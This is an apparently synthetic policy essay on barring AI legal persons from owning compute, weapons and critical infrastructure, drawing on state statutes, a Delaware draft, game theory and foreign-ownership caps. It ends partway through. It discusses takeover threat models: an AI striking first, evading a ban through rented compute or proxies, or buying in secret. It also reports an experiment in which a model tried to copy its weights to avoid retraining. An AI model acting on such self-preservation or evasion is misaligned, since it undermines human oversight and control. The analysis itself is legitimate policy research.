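# Barring AI legal persons from acquiring compute, weapons and critical infrastructure

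## AI legal persons and the idea of banning them from some kinds of property

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. When a company buys a warehouse, the company owns it, and the shareholders own only their shares. No shareholder can sell the warehouse or move into it, and if one goes bankrupt, the creditors can take the shares but not the building. The company also signs contracts in its own name, so an unpaid supplier sues the company, not the people who own or run it. A company has no mind, so the law counts certain acts of its directors and employees as acts of the company.

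An *AI legal person* is an AI system, or an entity run by one, that the law lets own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Legal persons don't all have the same capacities. A company can own land but cannot vote or marry, and a twelve-year-old can own land but in most places cannot make a binding contract to sell it. A legislature could therefore give an AI system some capacities and withhold others, without deciding whether the system is conscious or deserves anything.

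Some scholars favour creating AI legal persons, mainly because an AI system that could own things and enforce its contracts might have more to gain from trade with people than from conflict with them. Critics may worry about what the system would buy. One answer is to grant it general property rights but exclude computing power, weapons and critical infrastructure. A rule like this, which allows a legal person to own most things but forbids named kinds of property, is an *asset-class ban*.

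The proposed ban covers compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI (chiefly specialised chips in data centres), because an AI system needs it to run more copies of itself or to train a more capable successor. It covers weapons because their holder can take by force what it would otherwise have to pay for. It also covers critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger a country's safety or economy, such as power, water and communications, because whoever can switch them off has leverage over everyone who depends on them.

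An AI legal person could run a shop without owning weapons or critical infrastructure, but it cannot operate at all without compute. Barring it from all compute would amount to switching it off. A ban therefore has to forbid some ways of owning or using compute and allow others, or allow small amounts and forbid large ones.

### Ownership, control and use

Ownership, control and use of a data centre can belong to three different firms. The landlord has ownership because it holds title to the building and the chips. The operator has control because it runs the data centre under contract, and its staff decide which customers get access, replace failed machines, and can cut anyone off. The tenant has use, meaning the benefit of the asset, because it rents ten thousand of the chips for six months and trains a model on them.

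A ban on owning compute would still let an AI legal person rent it, and a renter can train a model and keep it. With a power grid, the worry is the operator, since a contractor with access to the control room can black out a city without owning any of the grid. In both cases the danger depends little on who holds title, which is a problem for any rule based on title.

The most important question for the whole idea is whether a ban on buying compute would stop self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its own work to make itself or its successors more capable. The ban might only push the system to rent chips, partner with firms that own them, and buy through proxies.

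### States that deny AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI legal persons altogether, or tried to. Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, enacted in 2022, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" in the state. North Dakota added a similar exclusion to its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Judging by these lists, the legislators were at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about software.

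The Idaho and Utah statutes prevent an AI system from being a legal person, but they do not clearly cover a company that an AI system runs, because the legal person is then the company, and both states allow companies to be persons. An AI system that directs a company's purchases gets most of what personhood would have given it, so anyone drafting an asset-class ban would need to account for this gap.

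Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, is broader. As introduced, it would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning or holding title to any property. It would also bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, which would close much of the gap in the Idaho approach. Such a rule would make a special list of dangerous assets unnecessary. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, when the current two-year session closes.

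### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), is considering the opposite course. In June 2026, a state committee on the business uses of AI proposed a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). An AI agent, meaning software that takes actions toward a goal without routine human supervision, would manage it.

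It is debatable how far existing law already allows this. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued publicly for the plan in *Fortune*, starting from a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which held that the statutes of several states already leave room for software to run a company by itself. Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's secretary of state, has told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech. The two views are compatible if a human sets the company up and then leaves the software to run it. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, pointed out that Patibanda-Sanchez would administer the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

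The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2 with the sponsor's name left blank, would let an AIC have any lawful purpose except banking. It does not restrict the kinds of assets an AIC can own. Its definition of property covers everything "real, personal, or mixed or tangible or intangible", which includes chips, rifles and substations. The banking exception has little to do with AI, since Delaware's ordinary LLC statute has the same one.

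Other laws would still apply. The committee in charge of the scheme could exempt a participant from particular Delaware rules, but a state cannot waive federal law on firearms or nuclear reactors. The draft's closest thing to a limit on what an AIC may buy is the statement of purpose, a "reasonably detailed" description of its business that it must file with the state. An AIC has the power to do whatever is necessary or convenient within that purpose. The member (the AIC's single owner) writes the statement and may amend it at any time, although the company can be shut down for acting outside its approved application.

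The capital rules would restrain purchases only incidentally. An AIC must hold at least a minimum amount of cash or near-cash, set by the secretary of state, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. It must also be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. The draft gives no figure for the minimum. If it were $1 million, an AIC with $5 million in cash and no debts could spend $4 million on chips and still meet both numerical tests, because it would keep $1 million in cash and the chips would count as assets.

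The AIC would hold title to its property, the AI agent would control it, and the member would receive the profits and whatever is left when the company winds up. The member can dissolve the AIC at will and can change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although press accounts describe a company that could sue at the agent's direction. This is a rather limited kind of AI legal person, because the software can run a business but has nothing of its own to lose. The argument from trade seems to require that it have something to lose. A proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, goes further. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes a company with no human shareholder, owner or director.

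The Delaware draft contains a small restriction on ownership that shows how such restrictions can be evaded. An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, presumably to prevent chains of AI-run companies with no human at the end. But a Delaware limited liability company may be a member, and nothing in the draft stops an AIC from owning one. An AIC could therefore recreate the chain by placing an ordinary company between itself and another AIC. The committee could refuse an applicant that tried this, provided it found out who owned the intermediate company.

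That committee could also impose an asset-class ban without any change to the draft. The scheme is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved participants, and the committee may attach conditions or limitations to each approval, which could include "no purchase of AI chips". The other controls on the agent are fairly strong. Each applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent. The secretary of state could suspend a participant at once and order its AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its conduct harms the state's interests. Participants may deal only with other entities, not with individual consumers. A trial may last 24 months and the sandbox 30, and the whole act would expire after 36.

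### Liability and the objections from Congress

So far, the debate over the draft has been about who pays when an AIC does harm. The member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely for being its member. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time, a victim also cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was just the member's instrument or agent. The member loses these protections if they used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that they knew or should have known fell outside its stated purpose.

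James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26, 2026 to object. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Comer mainly objects that the new entity would help human owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by the AI. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026) reports a second objection, that opaque interests may be using state AI programmes to capture regulators and keep out competitors. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer also complains of a lack of transparency. The draft gives critics strong grounds for that complaint, because it exempts participants'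 filings from public-records requests and bars appeals of the state committee's decisions.

According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification. Supporters answer that a legal identity makes an autonomous system's actions traceable and gives victims someone to sue. Delaware also has money at stake, since corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue.

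The liability objection is partly right, but neither side's account captures the conflict between two of the draft's provisions. One requires the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors may enforce that duty. Read literally, this means that if a huge court judgment left the AIC short of capital, the member would have to make up the shortfall, which is close to unlimited liability. But another section frees the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and a member might dissolve the company before it did.

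The answer may not matter much for the assets on the banned list. Damages work when the defendant can pay them, and hardly any defendant could pay for a regional blackout or an armed attack. This is the argument for banning the purchase beforehand instead of suing afterwards. None of the reported objections to the AIC makes this argument or addresses what such a company should be allowed to own. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of November 19. TechSpot expects it to be introduced in 2027.

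### Montana's right to compute

Montana law makes a ban on compute in particular harder to justify. The state's Right to Compute Act, in force since 2025, allows government actions that restrict the ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" only if they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test American courts apply to any law. The Act protects renting as well as owning, so a Montana ban on renting compute would face the same test as a ban on buying it.

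It is less clear whether an AI legal person could invoke the act. The act bases its protection on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression, and an AI-run company is not a citizen in any ordinary sense. But the operative words protect an ability without specifying whose it is, and companies routinely enforce property rights in court. A claim by the company's owner would be simpler. A company like Delaware's has a human or corporate owner, and a Montanan who invested in one could argue that the ban restricts the owner's own use of computers. A court seems likely to at least hear that argument.

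Such a challenge might not succeed. A state could reply that keeping AI systems from amassing the means to improve themselves is a compelling interest, and that the ban is narrow because it leaves everyone else's chips alone. The act itself provides for AI control of critical infrastructure and calls for a risk-management policy in those cases. The act could also complicate a patchwork of state rules, but as a state statute it could not block a federal ban.

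No government has yet barred an AI legal person from acquiring a class of assets, so all the evidence on whether such a ban would work is indirect. It comes from theoretical arguments about what an AI system would do with property, the text and track record of existing laws that bar some people and companies from certain assets, the market for rented computing power, and trials and measurements of AI systems.

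## The theoretical case for and against withholding compute and weapons

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the fullest case that AI legal persons would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The argument requires that the system act strategically and pursue long-term goals that partly conflict with human ones. The system need not be conscious, so saying that it "wants" something only describes how it behaves.

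Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping control, but an all-out fight with humanity could destroy it. Rights make little difference at either extreme, so the argument concerns moderate-power systems. The worry is that a moderate-power system could become a high-power one by buying compute and weapons.

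### Conflict without rights

Under present law, the company that builds an AI system owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do so, since a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. A capable system would foresee this and have reason to resist. In their model, each side either ignores the other or attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining the system counts as an attack by humans.

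| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

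Threatening the system with punishment does not help, because it already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein think that a law against deleting AI systems would do little better. Every such concession requires humans to give something up, so the system would expect them to repeal the law when it became inconvenient. The model's results can also depend heavily on invented numbers. A right against deletion can produce a peaceful outcome, provided humans keep to it, with payoffs of 5,000 for a successful attack but not with payoffs of 3,999, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

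### How trade changes the game

Contracts give both sides an alternative to attacking. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans own all the computers and the AI system needs compute for any goal it has, so it invents a vaccine in exchange for compute. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but an attack ends the game and trade can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. The system also needs property rights, or anyone could take its earnings, and the right to sue people who damage it, or humans could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

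The sum leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is too optimistic. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so attacking is always better. Trade beats attack only if the discount per trade is below 0.06%. A system that trades thousands of times a day might easily meet that condition, but one that sells a vaccine every few years would not.

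Even when trade is worth more than conflict, peace is not guaranteed, because each side is better off trading if it expects the other to trade, and attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and see legal rights partly as a signal of whether to expect trade or attack. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But those studies are about human societies, where neither trading partner could spend its earnings on making itself more intelligent.

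### When rights increase the danger

Salib and Goldstein give three conditions under which rights would raise the risk instead of lowering it: the system has moderate power when it receives the rights, it can use them to increase its power meaningfully, and the increase takes it all the way to high power, where it no longer fears a fight or gains from trade. Rights would then delay a fight that humans might have won until the system was powerful enough to be certain of winning.

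They still conclude that rights would probably reduce the risk overall. Their conclusion depends heavily on the premise that conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain if it has no rights. Someone who thinks people could live alongside such a system for decades without granting it anything should find the three conditions much more worrying.

The proposal does come with limits. The core package consists of contract, property and the right to sue for damage, with no right to self-improvement or reproduction. Salib and Goldstein suggest duties to go with it:

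- The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight.
- It could forbid them from investing in weapons or political influence.
- It could require them to log the tasks for which they use compute, cooperate with monitoring, and hand over copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

This comes close to a ban on owning weapons, but it restricts only the use of compute, since a system could own any number of chips if it kept the log and did not train a better version of itself.

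Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the system become ungovernable, not on the harm done so far, because a system that secretly trains a more capable successor may not have hurt anyone yet. But the largest penalties would be due just when nobody could collect them. As with damages for a blackout, this is a reason to stop the purchase beforehand.

### Why a foreseen shift in power is dangerous

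Salib and Goldstein also give a bargaining example in which war between humans and an AI system would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40% from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives both more than 40% is better for both, and such splits exist because peace saves the 20% that war would destroy.

Suppose the system buys compute and weapons until its chance of winning is 90%. From war, it expects 72% and humans expect 8%. Peace is still possible, since a split of 80% for the system and 20% for humans gives both more than war would.

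| AI's chance of winning | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | Humans' share under a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 75% | 60% | 20% | 20–40% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |

A very unequal balance of power need not cause a war, but there is a danger of war while the balance is changing and both sides can see where it is going. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains this danger through the commitment problem, which is one of its answers to why states fight when a bargain would spare them the losses. A side that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

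In the example, humans who fight at even odds expect 40%. If they wait until the system has a 90% chance of winning, they can get at most 28%, because the system would fight rather than accept less than 72%. Both sides would prefer a deal that lets the system grow but leaves humans 45% permanently to fighting at even odds. But once the system had grown, nothing would force it to keep the deal. Humans know this, so they have reason to strike while the odds are even. The system can foresee that, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hide what it is buying.

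Paying humans in advance would help only for a while. Suppose the resources provide an income of 100 a year, and the system gives up all of the first year's income. Humans get 100 that year and at most 28 in each later year. After six years they have received at most 240, which equals the expected total from fighting at the start, at 40 a year. From the seventh year on, they would have done better to fight.

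Fearon also discussed bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as strategic territory. A state may refuse to give up even a small island if a rival could use it to demand more later. Compute and weapons also put their holder in a position to demand more, whereas an ordinary warehouse does not. This seems to be the best theoretical reason for restricting only a few kinds of property.

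A ban would work by preventing the shift, but it would not have to prevent all of it. If the system's chance of winning rose only to 75%, humans could still get up to 40% peacefully, which is as much as they expect from fighting now. The example therefore allows the system's chance of winning to rise by 25 percentage points, or by 12.5 if the two sides split the gains from avoiding a fight equally. This favours capping the system's compute over prohibiting it entirely.

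Weapons deserve stricter treatment because some would change how much a war destroys as well as who is likely to win. A weapon that kills people but spares buildings would leave more resources intact, so the two sides would have less to gain from avoiding war. If war destroyed only 5% of resources, an increase of slightly more than five percentage points in one side's chance of winning would be enough to make an early strike worthwhile.

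No one can put real numbers into this example, because nobody knows how buying ten thousand chips would change an AI system's chance of winning a war, or whether the odds would ever be close to even. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the odds. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that they often don't, and have reasons to bluff. A ban that led an AI system to buy in secret would make that problem worse, since humans would have to guess what the system held.

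Treating humanity as a single player also hides the conflict between individual sellers' interests and those of humans as a group. A firm that sells chips to an AI system keeps all of the profit but bears only a tiny part of the loss in humanity's bargaining position. It will probably sell, even if humans as a group would be better off refusing. If the bargaining argument is right, a law is necessary because the decision can't be left to sellers.

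### What a ban on compute would cost

Salib and Goldstein discuss the danger of a foreseen shift, but mainly as an objection to rights against deletion. They think trade avoids this danger because it increases the total instead of dividing a fixed amount. This is right only if the gains are large enough.

Suppose that peaceful trade would add 15 to the original 100. At 90% odds, the AI system still settles for 72, so humans can get up to 43. That is more than the 40 they expect from striking now, so peace holds. But an AI system is most likely to want compute in exchange, so a compute ban reduces the gains from trade.

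If the ban cuts those gains from 15 to 5 but keeps the system's chance of winning down to 60%, the system settles for 48 and humans can get up to 57, so they have no reason to strike. If the ban cuts the gains by the same amount but the system rents chips or buys through proxies and reaches 90% anyway, humans can get at most 33. That is less than the 40 they can expect from an early strike, so striking becomes worthwhile. A ban that fails to prevent the shift can therefore be worse than no ban.

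It is unclear whether a ban would reduce trade that much if AI systems evaded it. A system that got around the ban would obtain much of the compute it wanted, though it would have to pay middlemen, and cautious firms might refuse to deal with it.

### Compute as wages and compute as property

A ban could avoid much of its downside by letting an AI legal person earn the use of compute without owning any. A drug company might give the system a million hours on its chips in exchange for a vaccine, and the system could use that time for its own projects. The compute would serve as wages, and the company would still own and control the chips. If the system could buy chips as property, it would keep them after its contracts ended.

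Wages could also keep trade going for longer if AI systems spent them on renting chips from humans. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in resources preserves peace only until the resources have moved to whoever values them most. After that, humans need something else to sell, and their labour may eventually be worth nothing to an AI system. If humans rent out a chip instead of selling it, they can offer it again the next month. But if humans held all the chips, an AI system could seize them all in one successful attack, and it would have less property of its own to lose.

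Limiting what AI systems own could also help deter them from war. Salib and Goldstein propose ensuring that AI systems have a lot to lose from war, for example with an emergency mechanism that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. People could live without those chips much more easily than an AI system could, but a system with a large stockpile would have little to fear from a halt in production.

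Paying AI systems in wages would not by itself stop self-improvement, since a system that rents compute can still train a model and keep it. The advantage of wages is that someone else runs the machines and can measure the work, inspect it and cut it off. If that operator never inspects the work, a ban on ownership only makes the system rent compute instead of buying it. In theory, the ban therefore needs something like Salib and Goldstein's logging duty, applied to both the operator and the system.

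The same dependence gives the operator power over the system. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that this power is dangerous for both sides. Threatening to destroy an AI system controls it only if the system values its own survival and its makers have a permanent advantage in information and physical power. Sekatskaya expects that advantage to disappear as systems overtake people in speed and intelligence. Until then, the threat encourages systems to hide their goals.

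The paper's main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model faced retraining that conflicted with its values and tried to copy its weights out of the company's reach 35–80% of the time. It did so 0.5% of the time when it had no information about the new training.

A system that rents all its compute always depends on the owner to keep it running, which is an argument for letting it own the compute it runs on. This is a fair point, because humans have a commitment problem too and can't bind themselves never to shut the system down. But the threat in the experiment was retraining, and owning some chips would not have removed it. Ownership would also shorten the period of human advantage that a ban is meant to prolong. A possible compromise is to let a system own enough compute to keep itself running, but far too little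 to train a successor.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest another way to make the threat less severe. They distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and state so that it can resume. A system that expected to resume would have less reason to strike first than one facing deletion. They also note that a state can already dissolve any AI person modelled on a company. But dissolving a company does not stop software that is running on its own chips. Someone else must control the machines to do that, which is easier to arrange when the system rents them. Alexander and Simon add that in life-or-death conflicts only the stronger rights of natural persons may reliably produce cooperation, so Salib and Goldstein's package might not be enough.

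### Whether a ban would weaken property rights in general

Guive Assadi makes a different case for AI property in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI training environments to leading labs. He argues that AI systems that owned property would want property to stay secure, and would therefore leave human property alone. This could hold even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends.

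In Assadi's example, 49 US states could amend the Constitution and divide up roughly a trillion dollars of Alaskan property, but each would then worry about being next. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could clearly distinguish owners who still do useful work from those who don't. Assadi replied that a system that is useful today can expect newer ones to overtake it, which would put it in the second group.

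Assadi would let AI systems hold any kind of property that a human can. Barring them from some classes of asset makes the right to own something depend on what kind of being the owner is, and Assadi's argument relies on AI systems not treating humans that way. But the Alaskan example is about confiscation, and a ban on future purchases would not take away anything AI systems already own. A ban would be much less threatening if it came before AI systems owned any chips than if it forced them to sell. Assadi also imagines that humans might own the companies that supply compute, and a ban on AI ownership would protect those owners' income.

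Assadi's own reasoning provides an argument for limiting compute. A system fears being next only if it expects to become obsolete, and one with enough compute to keep upgrading itself might not expect that. Assadi answered a similar point by saying that humans might be upgraded too. That may be possible, but Filan is probably right that software is easier to upgrade than a brain.

### The case against any AI personhood

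*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects AI legal persons altogether, whether modelled on human beings or on companies. Much of the paper argues that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, they would lack the kind of consciousness personhood requires. Salib and Goldstein's case is about incentives, so this does not answer it. The more relevant objection is that AI systems would use almost any right to obtain further ones, until people had lost control. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) argues that this follows from the purpose of rights, which is freedom from control. Hoel and Aguirre would instead require that natural persons control every AI system, that AI systems be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court.

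Granting AI systems some rights need not lead to granting them all. Companies have owned property for centuries and still cannot vote. If Salib and Goldstein are right, refusing personhood is also risky, because it leaves a moderately powerful AI system with nothing to lose.

The objection is stronger when applied to the ban itself, because a wealthy AI legal person could fund a campaign to repeal it. Doing so would not break the ban, since the usual list of compute, weapons and critical infrastructure leaves out political influence. Hoel points out that American companies may already spend money to influence elections, and that an AI system running a company would inherit this right. Salib and Goldstein suggest a duty not to invest in political influence, which would close this gap if courts allowed a legislature to impose it.

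## Statutes that cap foreign ownership of broadcasters, reactors and airlines

Foreigners can buy most kinds of property in the United States, but federal law limits how much of a broadcaster, a nuclear reactor or an airline they may own. These limits are a close model for barring AI legal persons from acquiring certain classes of assets. They are also fairly close to *bright-line rules*, which forbid a defined act without weighing individual cases.

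Each statute enforces its limit through licensing. A company needs federal permission to broadcast, run a reactor or carry paying passengers, and the statute specifies which owners make it ineligible.

### What the three statutes forbid

Section 310(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 bars a company from holding a broadcast licence if foreigners own or vote more than one-fifth of its stock. If another company controls the licence holder, the threshold is one-fourth of the parent's stock. Above that second threshold, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, may approve the licence, or refuse it if it finds that refusal serves the public interest. According to the FCC's *Commission Policies and Procedures Under Section 310(b)(4) of the Communications Act* (2013), the original aims were to protect ship-to-shore and government messages in wartime and to keep foreign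 propaganda off the air.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets no percentage limit on foreign ownership. Sections 103d, on commercial reactors, and 104d, on reactors for research and medicine, rule out any applicant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "knows or has reason to believe" is under foreign ownership, control or domination. The NRC regulation *Ineligibility of certain applicants* repeats the ban and the "reason to believe" test. Congress was opening nuclear technology to private firms for the first time and did not want foreign owners to endanger national defence. Under the NRC's 1999 review guidelines, a company counts as foreign-controlled if a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting its management or operations, even if it has never used that power.

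A US airline must be a "citizen of the United States", as defined in 49 U.S.C. § 40102(a)(15). US citizens must own or control at least 75% of the voting interest and have "actual control" of the company. The president and at least two-thirds of the directors and other managing officers must also be citizens. Congress set the 75% figure in 1938, when airlines depended on government mail contracts and the military expected to need their planes in a war. Regulators had considered actual control for decades before Congress added it to the statute in 2003.

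| | Broadcasters | Reactors | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most that foreigners may hold** | 20% directly, 25% of a controlling US parent | No figure | 25% of votes |
| **Limits on managers** | None since 1996 | None in the statute | President and two-thirds of the board and managing officers must be citizens |
| **Test of control** | Actual working control, however exercised | Owned, controlled or dominated | Actual control by citizens |
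| **Can the agency allow more?** | Yes for the parent, no for direct stakes | Since 2024, for owners from most rich democracies and India | No |

Buyers know in advance what a percentage cap allows, so they can arrange their shares to stay just under it. The "dominated" test is much harder to get around, but an applicant may spend years finding out whether it applies. The airline statute uses both kinds of test, so a company that meets the percentage limit can still fail.

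### Tracing a stake through a chain of companies

Any ownership cap needs a method for counting indirect stakes. The FCC has the most detailed one, in rules published in April (Federal Register, 2026) that took effect on May 11.

Suppose Congress extended section 310(b) to AI legal persons and treated them as foreigners, and that one of them owned 40% of the shares and votes of an American corporation, which in turn owned 60% of the company that holds a television licence. For equity, the FCC multiplies the percentages along the chain. It does the same for votes, except that it counts a link of 50% or more, or one that carries actual control, as 100%, because whoever controls a company decides how to use all of its votes in the next company down.

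| | AI's stake in the parent | Parent's stake in the licence holder | AI's attributed stake in the licence holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equity** | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| **Votes** | 40% | 60%, counted as 100% | 40% |

The FCC applies the 25% test to the parent, where the AI legal person has 40% of both shares and votes, so the stake exceeds the threshold even though the equity figure is 24%. The 20% limit does not apply, because it does not cover stakes held through a controlling US parent. The licence holder would therefore need the FCC's approval before the AI's stake in the parent went above 25%. It would also need specific approval for this investor, as it would for nearly any foreign investor with more than 5%, or more than 10% if the investor is passive.

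Because votes and equity are counted separately, adding another company to the chain can affect them differently. If the AI owned 40% of a holding company that owned 60% of the parent, it would have only 24% of the parent's equity, but its votes would still count as 40%, which is over the limit. Two minority stakes in a row could stay under the limit. An owner with 49% of a company that has 49% of the parent is counted as holding 24.01% of both equity and votes, provided neither stake gives its holder actual control.

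Repeating this through a second chain of ownership would not work, because the FCC adds all foreign stakes together. Adding stakes together would be especially useful for limiting AI ownership, because the FCC's separate rule for investors who act as a group covers only people or entities that have agreed to act together. A thousand copies of one model might vote the same way without any agreement. A limit on the combined stake of all AI legal persons would still cover them, but it would also treat unrelated systems as if they were acting together.

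If a limited liability company's manager is not a member, and so owns none of the company, the FCC still credits the manager with all of its voting power. An AI agent running a company of the kind Delaware is considering would be in much the same position, since a human or corporate member would own everything. A cap on shareholdings alone would not cover the agent, but the FCC's method would credit it with 100% of the votes. The FCC uses this figure only to decide whose involvement needs approval, and expressly does not treat it as a finding of control.

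Community and educational radio stations often have no shareholders, so the FCC divides the votes equally among board members. Each member of a five-person board normally has 20%. A board might hand its decisions to an executive, and the FCC examines such cases individually. An AI-run foundation would present the same problem if its human board approved whatever the software proposed.

### When the percentage does not settle who is in control

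A foreign company may have considerable influence over an airline even if Americans hold the required share of the votes. In its application for certification, Virgin America, which the British Virgin Group helped to found, presented American investors as holding 75% of the votes. The Department of Transportation tentatively refused the application in December 2006, largely because of Virgin Group's influence. Virgin Group had recruited the chief executive, supplied much of the money and licensed the brand, and its contracts gave it a say in important decisions. The department approved the airline in 2007 after a restructuring that put Virgin Group's voting shares in a trust and required the chief executive to leave.

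The department could insist on these changes because the airline could not fly without its certificate. The department also had plenty of documents to examine, including loan agreements and the brand licence. An AI system might influence a company just by giving its managers good advice, which would leave much less for an investigator to find.

Toshiba's part in the South Texas Project, a plan for two new reactors, raised the question of whether money alone gives control. Toshiba owned only about 10% of the company developing the reactors, but it paid most of the continuing costs after its American partner, NRG Energy, stopped investing in 2011. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the project was under foreign domination. A licensing board disagreed in 2014 because the company's rules kept decisions on nuclear safety and security in American hands. The NRC let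 the board's decision stand and issued the licences in 2016, but the reactors were never built.

The French state-controlled utility EDF and an American partner, Constellation Energy, planned to build a reactor called Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland. EDF bought out Constellation's half of the project in 2010. A licensing board ruled in 2012 that a company wholly owned by EDF was ineligible for a license, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission upheld the decision in 2013. The commission had already allowed EDF to own 49.99% of the company that owned the two working reactors on the same site. The statute sets no percentage limit, but in practice the commission accepted a stake of just under half alongside an American partner and rejected full ownership.

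Paramount, the owner of the CBS television network, has revived the argument about money because it wants to buy Warner Bros. Discovery with about $24 billion from the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026) lists their planned stakes as 15.1%, 10.6% and 12.8% of the equity, with no votes. The family of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, and the American investment firm RedBird would keep all the voting shares. To decide who needs approval, the FCC treats each fund as if it held the same share of the votes as of the equity.

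In a letter to the FCC, Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman, objects that a company that depends on its largest shareholders for money is beholden to them whether or not they can vote. FCC staff approved the investment in September anyway. *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the official who signed the decision was persuaded that the funds would have no influence over the stations. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that an investment this large buys influence over "what gets said and made".

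The objection seems stronger for Toshiba than for the Gulf funds. Toshiba was paying the bills as they came in and could have stopped. Shareholders who have already paid for their shares cannot make the company return the money, so their leverage comes mostly from the prospect of further investment. Paramount wants to keep that prospect open, since it asked for advance permission for each fund to hold up to 20%.

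An AI legal person with money could pay for a data centre in exchange for non-voting shares, or lend the operator money month by month. It would not need influence over the operator if the contract entitled it to computing time. A cap on ownership and control would not cover that arrangement.

Drafters can write a broader test of control than "75% of the votes". Under the federal shipping statute, a company does not count as a citizen if any contract or understanding lets a foreigner direct a majority of its votes, or if a foreigner controls it by "other means". This would cover proxies and side agreements, but enforcement still depends on someone finding the agreement. The test also might not cover a contractor that runs a company's equipment but has no say over the company itself.

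### How the caps loosened

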